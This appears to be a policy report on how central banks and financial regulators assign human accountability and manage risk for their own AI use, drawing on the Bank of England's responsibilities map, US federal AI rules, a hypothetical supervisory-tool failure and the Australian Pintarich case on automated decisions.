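# Human accountability and integrated risk management for AI in central banks and financial regulators

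## What central banks and regulators use AI for, and what accountability means

Central banks and financial regulators oversee how commercial banks use artificial intelligence (AI), and they now use it themselves. Their staff use it to forecast inflation, search supervisory files, monitor payments for signs of crime and draft documents. In this report, human accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain and justify a decision that AI helped to shape. Integrated risk management means managing AI risks through the committees, controls and audits an institution already has.

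A central bank issues a country's currency and sets its short-term interest rates. It lends to banks that run short of cash in a crisis, and it usually runs or oversees the system through which banks pay one another. A financial supervisor licenses banks, insurers and other firms, keeps examining them, and intervenes when one looks unsafe. It can order a bank to hold more capital (owners' money that can absorb losses), and in the worst case it can take away the licence. Some countries separate these two jobs, while others give both to one institution. For example, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, is part of the Bank of England.

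### Why an AI error costs more here

AI failures can do more harm at a central bank or financial supervisor than in an ordinary office, where a garbled summary might waste an afternoon. A supervisor's files record which banks are short of cash and which borrowers have stopped paying, and a leak could start a bank run that the supervisor is trying to prevent. Supervisors also hold legal powers, and a bank that a faulty risk score has marked as dangerous cannot switch to another supervisor. Traders act within seconds on what a central bank publishes about interest rates, so errors in those documents can move markets. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in ASEAN* (Chadwick, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief for the central banks of Southeast Asia, points out that fluent AI text can hide errors and unsupported claims.

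Independence is the less obvious difference. Many legislatures bar ministers from telling the central bank where to set interest rates, because a government facing an election has a motive to cut them early and leave the inflation to its successor. Parliament or government sets the aim, often a target for inflation, and appointed officials decide how to meet it. Voters cannot remove those officials, so explaining decisions to parliament, the courts and the public has to partly replace elections as a way of holding them accountable. If the officials cannot explain a decision because it relied partly on a model they do not understand, the case for their independence is weaker. Chadwick and colleagues therefore treat AI governance as a matter of public accountability, and ask whether the systems can be "explained, audited, constrained, and governed within current mandates".

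### The main uses

Central banks have gone furthest with AI in economic analysis. Their economists use machine learning, software that finds patterns in data without a programmer writing out the rules, for "nowcasting", which means estimating the present state of the economy before the official statistics arrive. *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of turning text into numbers, using text such as the discussions of the committee that sets American interest rates. Chadwick and colleagues warn that such early estimates can bring false precision.

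Much of the material supervisors use is text. *The Bank's artificial intelligence (AI) strategy* (Bank of England, 2025) says the PRA is exploring models that categorise and extract information from board packs, the papers a bank's directors receive before a meeting, so that supervisors can query the packs. It also mentions an in-house anomaly detection model that checks whether the data firms submit are plausible. A misplaced decimal point in those data could make a sound bank look insolvent or an insolvent one look sound.

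In payments, the best-known example, Project Aurora, is still an experiment. The Nordic centre of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) Innovation Hub ran it to look for money laundering across many institutions' payments at once. Central banks own the BIS and use it as a meeting place. According to Fintech News, the methods tested in the project's first phase, which ended in 2023, detected up to three times as many complex schemes and cut false alarms by up to 80%. These are best-case results from a trial, and an authority might not get them in daily operation.

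Drafting is the most ordinary use and probably the most widespread. All staff at the Bank of England can use Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In August 2025 the Bank was also piloting generative AI, which produces text or code, to summarise meetings and documents.

These uses differ greatly in how much they leave to a person. The Bank of England distinguishes decision automation from decision augmentation. Decision automation uses AI, data analysis and business rules to make decisions "without any human involvement"; the Bank's examples are dynamic pricing and fraud detection. Decision augmentation uses the same methods to recommend a decision or several alternatives, as investment and pricing models do in the Bank's examples. Augmentation is more commonly called decision support, a term that also covers tools that supply only evidence or a score and leave people to make the recommendation.

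Some systems don't fit neatly under one definition. Pricing models appear under both headings, and a fraud detector could too. It makes a decision if it freezes a payment, but not if it queues the payment for an analyst, even though the software may be identical. Tools that rank cases are even harder to classify. Suppose a model ranks the filings of 200 banks by risk, and supervisors have time to read only 40. People decide about those 40, but unless someone checks the ranking, nobody decides about the other 160, although on paper the tool only supports decisions. This is a good reason to agree with Chadwick and colleagues, who would govern any system that supports decisions about regulated firms "as part of supervisory judgement".

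The Bank of England has not ruled automation out. Its strategy aims at augmentation and, "where appropriate", at automation for specific tasks.

### How far adoption has gone

In late 2024 the Irving Fisher Committee, a group of central bank statisticians hosted by the BIS, surveyed its members, and Araujo and colleagues report the results. A year later the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed a wider group, including securities, insurance and other regulators, for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum (OMFIF), a think tank for central banks and public investors, surveyed a much smaller group, and NDTV reported the results on 26 November 2025. The trade publication Central Banking tracks central banks' plans, most recently in *AI surges as focus for strategic planning*.

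| Survey | When | Who answered | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving Fisher Committee (Araujo and colleagues) | September–November 2024 | Central banks in 60 jurisdictions | 88% use generative AI; 25% have several AI uses in full production; about a third have an AI policy |
| OMFIF (NDTV) | Published November 2025 | 10 central banks managing about $6.5 trillion | More than 60% report that AI does not yet support core operations |
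| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | October 2025–January 2026 | 130 authorities, about 60 of them central banks | 48% exploring AI or not engaged with it; 33% piloting; 18% scaling up |
| Central Banking | 2026 | 44 central banks | 50% call AI a key goal of their strategic plan, up from 30.8% in 2025 |

The gap between 88% and 18% comes mostly from a difference in the questions asked. The 88% counts any use of generative AI, whereas the Cambridge researchers asked each authority to place itself on a scale of maturity. An authority whose staff summarise documents with a chatbot all day, but use AI for nothing else, could truthfully answer "yes" to the first question and "exploring" to the second. World Bank staff describe roughly this pattern in a contribution to the Cambridge report. By mid-2025, basic generative tools had spread widely among authorities in emerging and developing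 economies, but only a limited number used AI for core supervisory tasks.

Closer questions give closer answers. A quarter of the Irving Fisher Committee's respondents had several uses in production, and 20% of the Cambridge regulators put themselves on the top two rungs of the ladder. (The main text of the committee's report describes the 25% as a share of use cases. The note under the chart, which counts institutions, is more exact.)

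The samples also differ, but this explains only part of the gap. Nearly half of the committee's respondents were European, while 61% of the Cambridge regulators came from emerging and developing economies, where budgets are tighter and AI specialists scarcer. Only 10% of regulators in those economies had reached the top two rungs, compared with 33% in advanced economies. The mix of countries therefore lowers the Cambridge average, but even the advanced-economy figure is far below 88%. The OMFIF figure comes from ten institutions, whose answers probably concern how they invest their reserves. If all ten replied, "more than 60%" means at least seven institutions, which is too few to say much about supervisors in general.

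The surveys rely on self-reporting. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that its respondents volunteered, that those most enthusiastic about AI were more likely to do so, and that the maturity levels are unverified perceptions. This suggests that serious use was, if anything, rarer than the figures indicate. Market surveillance is the regulators' most common supervisory use of AI, at 31%, but that figure combines 22% in pilot or development with 9% in full deployment.

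The Irving Fisher Committee's 2024 figures are also getting old, and are better read as a record of early AI use than of current use. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report*, central banks' economics departments rated AI's effect on their work at an average of three out of five, up by almost half on 2023 and 2024. *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026), a January survey report from SEACEN, the training centre for Asia-Pacific central banks, covers the centre's member, associate and observer institutions. It presents AI as a growing strategic capability with unsolved problems of governance, ethics and staffing. The Irving Fisher Committee itself returned to the subject on 28 October 2026 with Cova's *AI readiness in central banks* (2026).

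The 2024 survey's findings most relevant to accountability concern who runs AI projects and under what rules. Individual business areas had set up around two thirds of the projects on their own initiative, and a dedicated unit managed only about a fifth. Only about a third of the central banks had any policy on using AI. Araujo and colleagues see advantages in this decentralised approach, since the people who need a tool know what it should do, but they also warn that risk management may go unsupervised. A small forecasting aid that two economists built for their own use could end up producing a figure that a governor quotes in public.

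### What accountability means

Officials use the word "accountability" loosely. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it more narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article that much later work on public bodies has followed. He describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

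British monetary policy shows all the parts of accountability. If inflation moves more than one percentage point from the 2% target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the Bank will do about it. Members of Parliament question the governor in public and publish their conclusions. The consequences are mild. Missing the target brings no fine and is not in itself grounds for dismissal. But Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence, and Parliament can change the law that governs the Bank.

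Now suppose that a machine-learning model had supplied the forecast behind the decision, and a member of Parliament asks why the Bank expected inflation to fall. The reply that the model predicted it would be true but would not answer the question. Officials would need to explain what data went into the model, how often it had been wrong before, what other evidence pointed the same way, and why they chose to rely on it. AI leaves the formal relationship between actor and forum intact, but it can make the actor's decisions harder to explain. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance notes the same difficulty in licensing, where a firm that is refused a licence may demand clear reasons, which an authority cannot get from an opaque model.

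Bovens also asks who the actor is when many people contributed to the result. An AI-assisted decision may involve a software company, a data team, an analyst, a manager and a committee. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or its head on behalf of everyone below. It can also hold every member answerable for what the group did, or each individual for their own part. All of these options have drawbacks. The head may have known nothing about the model. Judging each person by their own contribution is the fairest method, but an outsider can rarely find out who contributed what.

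People often run accountability together with three neighbouring ideas.

Responsibility for a task lies with whoever does the work. An analyst may be responsible for running a model every Monday without having to justify its use to anyone outside the team. The Bank of England's AI strategy requires all staff who use AI tools to take responsibility for managing the risks. That is a sensible rule for conduct, but it does not specify who would appear before a parliamentary committee if a tool went wrong.

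Legal liability is a court-enforced duty to compensate or to bear a penalty. Accountability can exist without liability. For example, British law protects the PRA from most claims for damages unless it acted in bad faith or breached human rights, but its senior officials still have to defend their decisions to Parliament.

Transparency can be mistaken for accountability, because publishing something can look like answering for it. An authority that posts a list of its AI systems on its website has been transparent, but no one has been held to account if nobody with standing to ask questions ever reads the list. Bovens treats transparency as helping accountability and often as a precondition for it, which is a more modest role than official strategies tend to give it.

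### Two claims to test

The policy brief by Chadwick and colleagues, which SEACEN published in June 2026, summarizes what many central banks now profess. Its first claim is that accountability must stay "with the institution and named decision-makers, not with vendors or software". These decision-makers should understand a model's purpose, its limits and the evidence behind it, and be able to challenge or override its output.

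The principle is easy to accept for software, since a program has no position to lose and cannot appear before a committee. It matters more in practice for vendors. In the Cambridge survey, 65% of regulators used internal workflows built on foundation models (large general-purpose models) supplied by outside companies, so the people who know most about the system often work for someone else. Regulators also cannot easily object to the principle, since many of them apply it to others. Asked who should be accountable when AI is used in finance, they most often put the main responsibility on the regulated firm, and only 9% favoured sharing it. World Bank staff found a similar view about the authorities' own work in emerging and developing economies, namely that supervisors must keep the final say over AI-assisted decisions and be able to explain them.

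The brief does not specify how "the institution" and the "named decision-makers" divide accountability. If only the institution is accountable, no individual has much reason to examine a model closely. Naming an official is no better if that person lacks the time or knowledge to question a model, because they can end up as little more than somebody to blame. Naming people is at least feasible, as the Bank of England's published map of its senior officials' responsibilities shows. But the brief is a set of recommendations and offers no evidence on whether the people named can do what the claim requires.

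The second claim is that AI governance belongs inside existing frameworks. Chadwick and colleagues mean a central bank's rules for buying software, protecting data, resisting cyberattacks, checking models and handling operational risk, along with its policy on supervision. They see no need for a separate bureaucracy for every AI issue, but want each central bank to settle who owns AI risk, how to assess it, and when to escalate a problem. Some central banks told the Irving Fisher Committee that they already work this way, and a January 2025 BIS report, quoted by PYMNTS, gave much the same advice.

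This is attractive because the existing frameworks already have staff, budgets and auditors, which a new AI office would have to acquire. But each framework may catch only the part of a problem it was built for. For example, a vendor might update a chatbot overnight, and the chatbot might then start to misstate a rule that supervisors rely on. The procurement team approved the contract a year ago, the cyber team sees no intrusion, and the model validators may never have classed a chatbot as a model. The second claim holds only if someone in that institution would still notice the error.

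## Assigning responsibility to a named official

The Bank of England requires the banks it supervises to record what each senior executive is responsible for, and it publishes the same kind of record about itself. This requirement comes from the Senior Managers Regime, which British regulators introduced in 2016 in response to failures exposed by the financial crisis. The regime is meant to make the most senior decision-makers in financial firms accountable for their actions, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026). A bank must name its senior managers, have the regulators approve them, and state what each is responsible for. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, the regulators can ask what that manager did to prevent it.

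No law requires the Bank of England to follow the regime, but in the foreword to its *Senior Managers Regime* (2025), the governor and the chair of the Bank's board write that it applies the core principles because it should meet the standards it demands of others. The regime may soon get lighter for firms. *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat their customers, wants to approve fewer senior managers and abolish the part of the regime covering staff below them. The Bank never applied that part to itself, so the change need not affect its arrangements.

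### How the Bank's record works

The regulators' rules contain a fixed, lettered list of "prescribed responsibilities", which cover areas such as whistleblowing and the production of accurate financial information. The Bank left out three that do not apply to it and split the one for capital and funding in two, which gives it 24. Its responsibilities map shows who holds each one.

The Bank also publishes an individual statement for everyone on the map, from the governor to the non-executive director who chairs the audit and risk committee. The statement repeats that person's prescribed responsibilities and adds "overall responsibilities" for areas of work, such as banknotes or the supervision of insurers. Someone with overall responsibility for an area has the final say over it below the Bank's board, the Court of Directors. They must also brief the Court about the area and bring it the decisions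 that only the Court can take.

Most of these entries mention a second person who runs the area day to day. For example, the chief cashier manages banknotes under the governor. The Bank's rule leaves overall responsibility with the senior manager when someone else does the daily work. A deputy governor therefore can't avoid responsibility for a faulty model by saying the data team was running it.

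In *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?*, Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out that the Senior Managers and Certification Regime has never required senior managers at commercial banks to perform every activity personally. Managers must instead show that they took reasonable steps to keep the activity under control. On that reading, handing work to software is another form of delegation.

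But a manager can ask a subordinate why they reached a conclusion and judge the answer, which is much harder with a large language model. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some in the industry find it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI they do not fully understand. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect some understanding. The FCA has the stronger argument if "understanding" means knowing what a system is for, how often it fails and when not to use it. A deputy governor can learn those things without being able to explain how a neural network produces a particular sentence.

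### Who answers for AI at the Bank

Neither the Bank's record nor the regulators' list for commercial banks has an entry for AI. The nearest entry in the Bank's record is data and analytics, for which the deputy governor for monetary policy and the chief operating officer share overall responsibility. The chief operating officer alone is responsible for information technology, information security and the risks of outsourcing critical functions.

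In its AI strategy, the Bank of England describes an AI governance committee that does the daily work of controlling AI, co-chaired by the chief data officer and the chief information officer. The committee writes the policies on AI, advises business areas on ethics and safety, looks for risks, makes sure staff can report them, and maintains the AI training curriculum. The Data and Analytics Board, an internal group of executives, receives reports on the strategy's progress.

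Neither co-chair has a published statement of responsibilities, so an outsider has to work out who answers for the committee from the reporting lines. One co-chair, the chief data officer, reports to both the deputy governor for monetary policy and the chief operating officer. The other, the chief information officer, also heads the technology directorate and reports to the chief operating officer. The chief operating officer is therefore the most junior official with authority over both co-chairs, and would be the natural choice if a member of Parliament wanted one official below the governor to explain the Bank's AI controls, but the Bank has not said so.

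A second line of responsibility runs through the business areas, which the strategy gives as much autonomy as possible. The deputy governor for prudential regulation, who is also chief executive of the PRA, has sole overall responsibility for supervising British banks. The deputy governor for monetary policy has the same responsibility for the analysis that goes to the committee setting interest rates. Each presumably answers for the AI their own staff use. The two lines meet only at the governor. If the AI governance committee thought a supervisory tool was unsafe and the PRA wanted to keep it, nothing in the published documents settles whose view would prevail before the dispute reached the governor.

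The shared entry for data and analytics also falls short of the Bank's own rules for firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026) requires a bank's map to give the reason for any shared responsibility and explain how each person carries it out in practice. When managers share a prescribed responsibility, each is fully accountable for it. The Bank's entry has the same wording in both officials' statements and gives no reason for the sharing or account of who does what. Its entry on financial crime is much better because it divides the work. The deputy governor for markets and banking puts the procedures into practice in that area, and the executive director for risk does so everywhere else.

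When the PRA told firms to allocate responsibility for the financial risks of climate change, the Bank followed the guidance itself. It made the deputy governor for financial stability responsible for climate risks to its policy work, and the chief operating officer responsible for those to its buildings and operations. The Bank could add a similar entry for AI in a few lines.

In July 2026 the Bank's website still carried the May 2025 version of the record. In 2025 the governor had overall responsibility for payments, but by June 2026, according to the Bank of England's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026), payments had become part of a deputy governor's title. An outsider who relied on the map could therefore have put a question to the wrong person. A commercial bank has up to six months to send the regulators a new map after a significant change, so the delay is not necessarily worse than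 the Bank would accept from others.

A named official may also leave the post. The Bank published its AI strategy on 21 August 2025, and its chief data officer, James Benford, left that month. The annual report lists his successor, Ben Martin, as starting in December and names nobody for the months between. The rule about delegation is most useful in such gaps, because the two senior managers above the post remained responsible for data and analytics whoever held it. Benford had conceded in *Data governance to set us free*, a speech on managing data and enabling the use of AI, that the Bank had "by no means cracked it".

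Minutes from February 2026 record directors on the Bank of England's Court telling Martin that the Bank needed to define its AI use cases and keep data secure while moving to new systems. At a meeting a few months later, according to the Bank, the audit and risk committee reported that it had discussed how the most advanced AI affects risks from suppliers. Court also approved changes to the list of decisions it reserves for itself at that meeting. The minutes do not record any decision about who is responsible for AI.

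Under the map, nearly every use of AI at the Bank falls within some senior manager's area, so a senior manager is responsible for a decision about a particular bank or interest rate whether or not AI contributed to it. The map does not settle who is responsible for AI across the Bank, including the standards every tool must meet and any decision to forbid one.

### The American alternative

The United States government started by having each agency appoint one official for AI as a whole. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 on how agencies should use AI. It gave each agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer. This officer advises the head of the agency, promotes and coordinates the use of AI, and can waive the memorandum's safeguards for a particular high-impact use after giving written reasons.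 The largest agencies also had to set up an AI governance board chaired by the agency's deputy head, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair. Agencies had to publish compliance plans.

Financial regulators are subject to only some of these requirements. The memorandum takes its definition of an agency from a federal statute that covers independent regulators and names the Federal Reserve Board and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Both therefore needed a chief AI officer and a compliance plan. The SEC appointed Valerie Szczepanik as its chief AI officer in August 2025 and put her in charge of a new AI task force. Only 24 large departments and agencies must have a governance board, and they do not include the SEC or the Federal Reserve. The requirement does cover the Treasury and therefore the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank supervisor within it.

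OMB also has less influence over the Federal Reserve than over most agencies, because the Federal Reserve funds itself without appropriations from Congress. The statute lists the Board in Washington but not the twelve regional Reserve Banks, whose staff do much of the everyday examination of banks. A Reserve Bank examiner could therefore use AI on the Board's behalf while working for an organisation that the memorandum does not name.

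The American design makes it easy to find the person in charge of AI policy, which is the weakest point of the Bank of England's map. It is less useful to a bank that disputes a supervisory finding. A chief AI officer can explain why the agency approved a tool, but did not examine the bank and usually cannot withdraw the finding. The title may also lead other executives to think that AI is not their responsibility.

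Lawyers for British financial firms have been debating a similar choice. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reports calls for the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failures under rules written for other purposes. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard raises the question of whether to create a dedicated senior management function for AI. For an authority's own use of AI, the two designs work better together. One executive can answer for the rules that apply to every AI tool, while the executive in charge of supervision answers for how supervisors use those tools. The authority then has to set out in writing the boundary between the two roles.

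The FCA will soon need to make a named official responsible for its own use of AI. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that the regulator intends to automate more of its supervisory work with AI and to intervene faster when it identifies potential problems at firms.

### Four roles in one supervisory finding

Responsibility for an AI tool is hard to assign partly because it covers several jobs. Someone looks after the tool, someone uses its output, someone makes the decision, and an executive answers for the whole arrangement. One person might do two of these jobs, but an authority should know who is doing each.

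The PRA has been exploring tools that let supervisors ask questions about a bank's board packs. In a hypothetical case, a supervisor uses one to check whether the board of a medium-sized bank discussed a breach of the bank's limit on liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets it keeps for emergencies. The tool finds no discussion in a year of papers. The supervisor drafts a finding that the board is not monitoring liquidity properly, a manager approves it, and the PRA tells the bank to improve. The bank replies that its board spent an hour on the breach. The tool missed the discussion because the minutes were in a scanned annex it could not read.

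The Bank has not published an assignment of roles for such a tool. The one below follows its map as closely as possible.

| Role | What this person must be able to explain | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the tool | What the tool is for, what it gets wrong and what has changed since its last test | A manager in the PRA's regulatory technology area |
| User of the output | What they checked before relying on it | The supervisor who drafted the finding |
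| Decision-maker | Why the evidence justified the finding | The manager who approved it, or a committee if more was at stake |
| Executive answerable for the system | Why the staff, rules and checks around the tool were good enough | The deputy governor for prudential regulation |

When the roles are separate, each person can be asked a question they can answer. The tool's owner can say whether they knew that it skipped scanned pages and whether they had told the supervisors. The supervisor could have opened the packs before accusing a board of neglect, especially since the accusation rested on the tool finding nothing. The manager who approved the finding could have asked how the supervisor established it, or put it to the bank first. The deputy governor would have to explain why the PRA had no rule about checking such results or, if it had one, why supervisors had too little time to follow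 it.

More than one of these people may have failed. A warning in the user guide would help the owner's case but weaken the supervisor's.

The executive is the hardest of the four to identify. The deputy governor for prudential regulation is the best choice here because that official's statement covers both supervising British banks and ensuring that the PRA takes decisions through its approved framework. The deputy governor can also tell supervisors to stop using the tool. If the fault lay in a platform that serves the whole Bank, the chief operating officer would have to explain the platform, but the deputy governor would still have to explain why supervisors relied on it.

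Buying the tool from a software company would not remove any of the roles. The owner would need to get information about faults and updates from the supplier, and might have to require it in the contract. The PRA takes the same view of commercial banks. In one of its hypothetical cases, managers fail to monitor an outside supplier, and the PRA treats the bank's own executives as potentially accountable.

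In a small central bank, one economist may build a tool, use it and recommend a decision based on its results. This may be unavoidable, but it means the person best placed to notice a fault also has the most reason to overlook it. At a minimum, the bank should require someone else to make the decision.

Chadwick and colleagues' phrase "named decision-makers" directly covers only one of the four roles. In the case of the missing minutes, the decision-maker could account for the finding fully and honestly and still be unable to explain why the tool overlooked a page.

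### Many hands

Officials can have clear roles, yet so many of them contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it may be hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He preferred to judge individuals by their own part rather than blame the head or the whole group. He asked whether a person's acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

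AI makes both parts of the test harder. It involves more people in the authority's decision, including engineers at a company that may never have heard of it. It also gives officials more opportunities to plead ignorance. The supervisor in the example did not know that the tool skipped scanned pages. Whether that is a good excuse depends on whether someone in that job should have found out, which will be clearer if the authority has already said who was responsible for checking.

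Assigning responsibility works differently for committees, because their members decide together. The nine members of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee vote on interest rates, and the published minutes record their votes, so each member can defend their own choice. The Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, tries to reach consensus and votes only if it can't. An outsider may learn what that committee decided but not which members had doubts about a model behind the decision.

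The Bank gives a partial answer in its *Senior Managers Regime* document. Its committees are collectively responsible for many of the core decisions, but individual deputy governors are responsible for the areas that supply the analysis. If a committee relies on an AI forecast, the deputy governor for the area that produced it is responsible for the forecast, while the committee's members are responsible for how they use it.

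The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) gives examples of similar situations at commercial banks. In one, senior executives give their board misleading papers that play down the risks of a new lending strategy, and the board approves the strategy. The PRA would look first at the executives. In another, the risk committee never advised the board on how much risk to take, and the PRA would consider action against the committee's chair. A chair has to make sure that the committee meets often enough, has the information it needs and allows members to challenge executives.

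The same reasoning applies to AI. If staff gave the Monetary Policy Committee a forecast from an untested model without disclosing that it was untested, the deputy governor for monetary policy would have the most to explain. If staff disclosed this and the members relied on the forecast anyway, the members would have the most to explain. The co-chairs of the AI governance committee would have to explain why the Bank's policies allowed a forecast from an untested model to reach the Monetary Policy Committee.

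One person can therefore answer for a process to which many people contribute. Thompson himself moved towards this idea in later work, arguing that particular individuals should be responsible for how an organisation is designed, so that somebody has to answer for the faults that let failures happen. Assigning responsibility this way is fair to the official, who has to defend only arrangements they had the power to change, and it gives them a reason to look for weak points before anything goes wrong.

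The decision-maker has to answer for the substance of a decision as well as the process. An official who answers only for the process can say, perhaps truthfully, that everybody followed it, even when the decision was terrible. The bank in the example would want someone to defend the finding or withdraw it, not just confirm that its supervisor had completed the checklist. Naming a senior executive therefore cannot replace naming the person who decided.

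### What can happen to the official

A senior manager at a commercial bank has a strong personal reason to ask questions about AI. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the regulators can act against managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their own area, or who break the conduct rules, which require reasonable steps to keep that area under effective control. The penalties include fines and bans from the industry.

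The Bank follows the regime voluntarily, so its officials do not face these penalties under the map. It enforces the principles on itself through annual assessments of its senior executives and reports to Court. Non-executive directors set the pay of the governors, the chief operating officer and the executive directors, so a serious failure could cost an official money. A deputy governor's term lasts five years, and the government can decline to renew it. The Bank of England Act 1998 also allows the Bank, with the finance minister's consent, to remove a governor or deputy governor who is unable or unfit to do the job. One bad decision based on a faulty model is unlikely to meet that test. For most senior officials, the more likely consequence is a damaged reputation, perhaps after an uncomfortable parliamentary hearing.

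Claims for damages are a more remote threat. The Bank of England says it will cover members of Court and the chief operating officer against personal civil liability for carrying out their functions, if they acted honestly, in good faith and not recklessly. It first gave these indemnities in 2000, with the Treasury's approval, and members of its monetary, financial and prudential policy committees have the same terms.

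For AI, the most important word is "recklessly". The Bank's annual report does not define it, but English courts have defined recklessness for a related civil wrong, misfeasance in public office, which is a deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. The leading case arose from the Bank's supervision of BCCI, an international bank that collapsed in 1991. Litigation Letter, a legal newsletter, summarises the test as not caring whether the harmful consequences happened. The judges wanted to provide a remedy for real abuses of power without exposing officials who had acted for the public good to weak claims.

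If a court read the indemnity in the same way, an official who asked sensible questions before relying on a flawed risk score would still be protected. An official who carelessly failed to ask would probably be protected too. An official could lose protection by hearing that the tool was wrongly marking sound banks as dangerous and continuing to use it without caring whether that was true. A written warning from the tool's owner would matter a great deal in such a case.

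An old Financial Times feature, reprinted by Central Banking, criticised the arrangement as "legal armour plating" and contrasted the members of Court with the former directors of Equitable Life, a life insurer, who were being sued for more than £3 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, since company directors can usually get insurance or an indemnity. There is also a good argument for protecting public officials, because a supervisor who could lose their house over an honest mistake would have a strong reason to leave a failing bank alone, or to follow a model's recommendation because it was easier to defend in court than their own judgement.

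The indemnity removes one of the few financial reasons a busy executive might have to examine an AI tool closely. Decisions about pay and reappointment have to provide that reason instead, and they can do so only if the people making them know which official was responsible for the tool.

The annual report does not list the co-chairs of the AI governance committee, or the supervisor and the tool's owner in the example, among the people with indemnities. But the PRA's statutory protection against most claims for damages extends to staff carrying out its functions, and a claimant would usually rather sue an institution than an employee. Junior staff are more likely to face workplace discipline than a lawsuit, and an internal inquiry may find it easier to discipline the supervisor who failed to open the board packs than the executive who gave the supervisor no time to read them.

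## When the law treats a decision as made by a human

The Bank of England's map of responsibilities shows outsiders whom to question about a decision, but it does not give that person the legal power to make it. A public authority needs a law that allows it to interfere with someone's rights, whereas a private company may generally do whatever the law does not forbid. For example, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows the PRA to cancel a bank's permission to take deposits if it appears to the PRA that the bank is failing, or is likely to fail, to meet certain minimum conditions. A court can quash the decision if the wrong person makes it or if nobody considers whether the conditions are met.

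A court can find a decision invalid decades later because the wrong person made it. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the Northern Irish politician Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from prison in the 1970s. His detention was unlawful because a junior minister had made the order, and the law required the Secretary of State to consider the matter personally.

### Who may exercise the power

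Parliament gives a power to a particular person or body partly for their expertise and partly because they answer to somebody. English law therefore starts from the rule that the holder of a power must exercise it personally. Cornerstone Barristers' *Delegation of functions* says delegation is limited because this protects the rule of law and because the holder must "address its mind to the issue".

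Ministers could not run their departments if they applied this rule literally. Under the Carltona principle, named after a wartime case, a civil servant may usually decide in the minister's name. Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions* that the official acts as the minister's "alter ego" and the decision is constitutionally the minister's own, so this is not delegation.

The Carltona principle assumes that somebody exercises judgement in the minister's place. *Around the Black Box* (Casale, 2021) uses it as a ground for challenging machine-learning decisions that no identifiable human took. This seems a better reading than extending the principle to software, because software cannot consider an argument as a minister must. The argument for extending it is that the judges in Carltona accepted the principle partly because a minister who gave important work to an unsuitable official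 would have to answer for that choice in Parliament, and a minister could answer for choosing an unsuitable program in the same way.

Unlike ministers, financial regulators mostly rely on written rules about delegation. By statute, the FCA can assign functions to a committee, an officer or a member of staff. Decisions go through more steps at the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. Its Supervisory Board drafts a decision, and its Governing Council adopts the draft by not objecting to it.

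The Governing Council cannot look closely at every case, so the European Central Bank's *Decision (EU) 2017/933* (2017) lets it delegate clearly defined kinds of decision if it sets out their scope and the conditions in detail. The Executive Board, which runs the ECB's daily business, then nominates heads of work units to take these decisions. Those heads sign the decisions they approve "on behalf of and under the responsibility of the Governing Council". A secretariat records each decision, the Governing Council receives a quarterly report, and the bank concerned can seek an internal review.

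Software cannot be added to this chain, because the Executive Board can nominate only heads of work units. A head of unit can still use a model to prepare a decision, and the rules set no limit on how much. A head who signed all of the model's recommendations without reading them would satisfy the signature rule. That would not settle whether the head had decided anything, a question that divided the judges in an Australian tax case.

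### Pintarich and the unread letter

In November 2014, Joe Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The official who handled the request had full authority to grant it but wrongly believed that a superior had to approve any waiver above A$75,000. He and Pintarich agreed by phone that Pintarich would pay the tax within a couple of months. According to the official's note, he would consider the interest in the meantime. Pintarich asked him to put the agreement in writing for his bank.

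The official entered some details into a template for bulk letters. A computer generated the letter, which went out from another location without his reading it. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 and described this "payout figure" as including interest. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter to lend him money, and he paid on time. The office then told him that it was still considering the interest, and a few months later it demanded about A$345,000.

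Pintarich argued that the tax office had already exercised its power to waive the interest through the letter, so it could not decide again. He lost by two judges to one in the Federal Court of Australia (*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, 2018). The majority agreed with him about the letter's natural meaning. But they held that a decision requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expresses it, and the official had reached no conclusion about the interest.

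Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have applied an objective test, asking whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He compared the official to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. If an agency could disown such a letter because of what its official had really been thinking, the public could not rely on anything it sent. He also thought the expectation of human thought behind each decision might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

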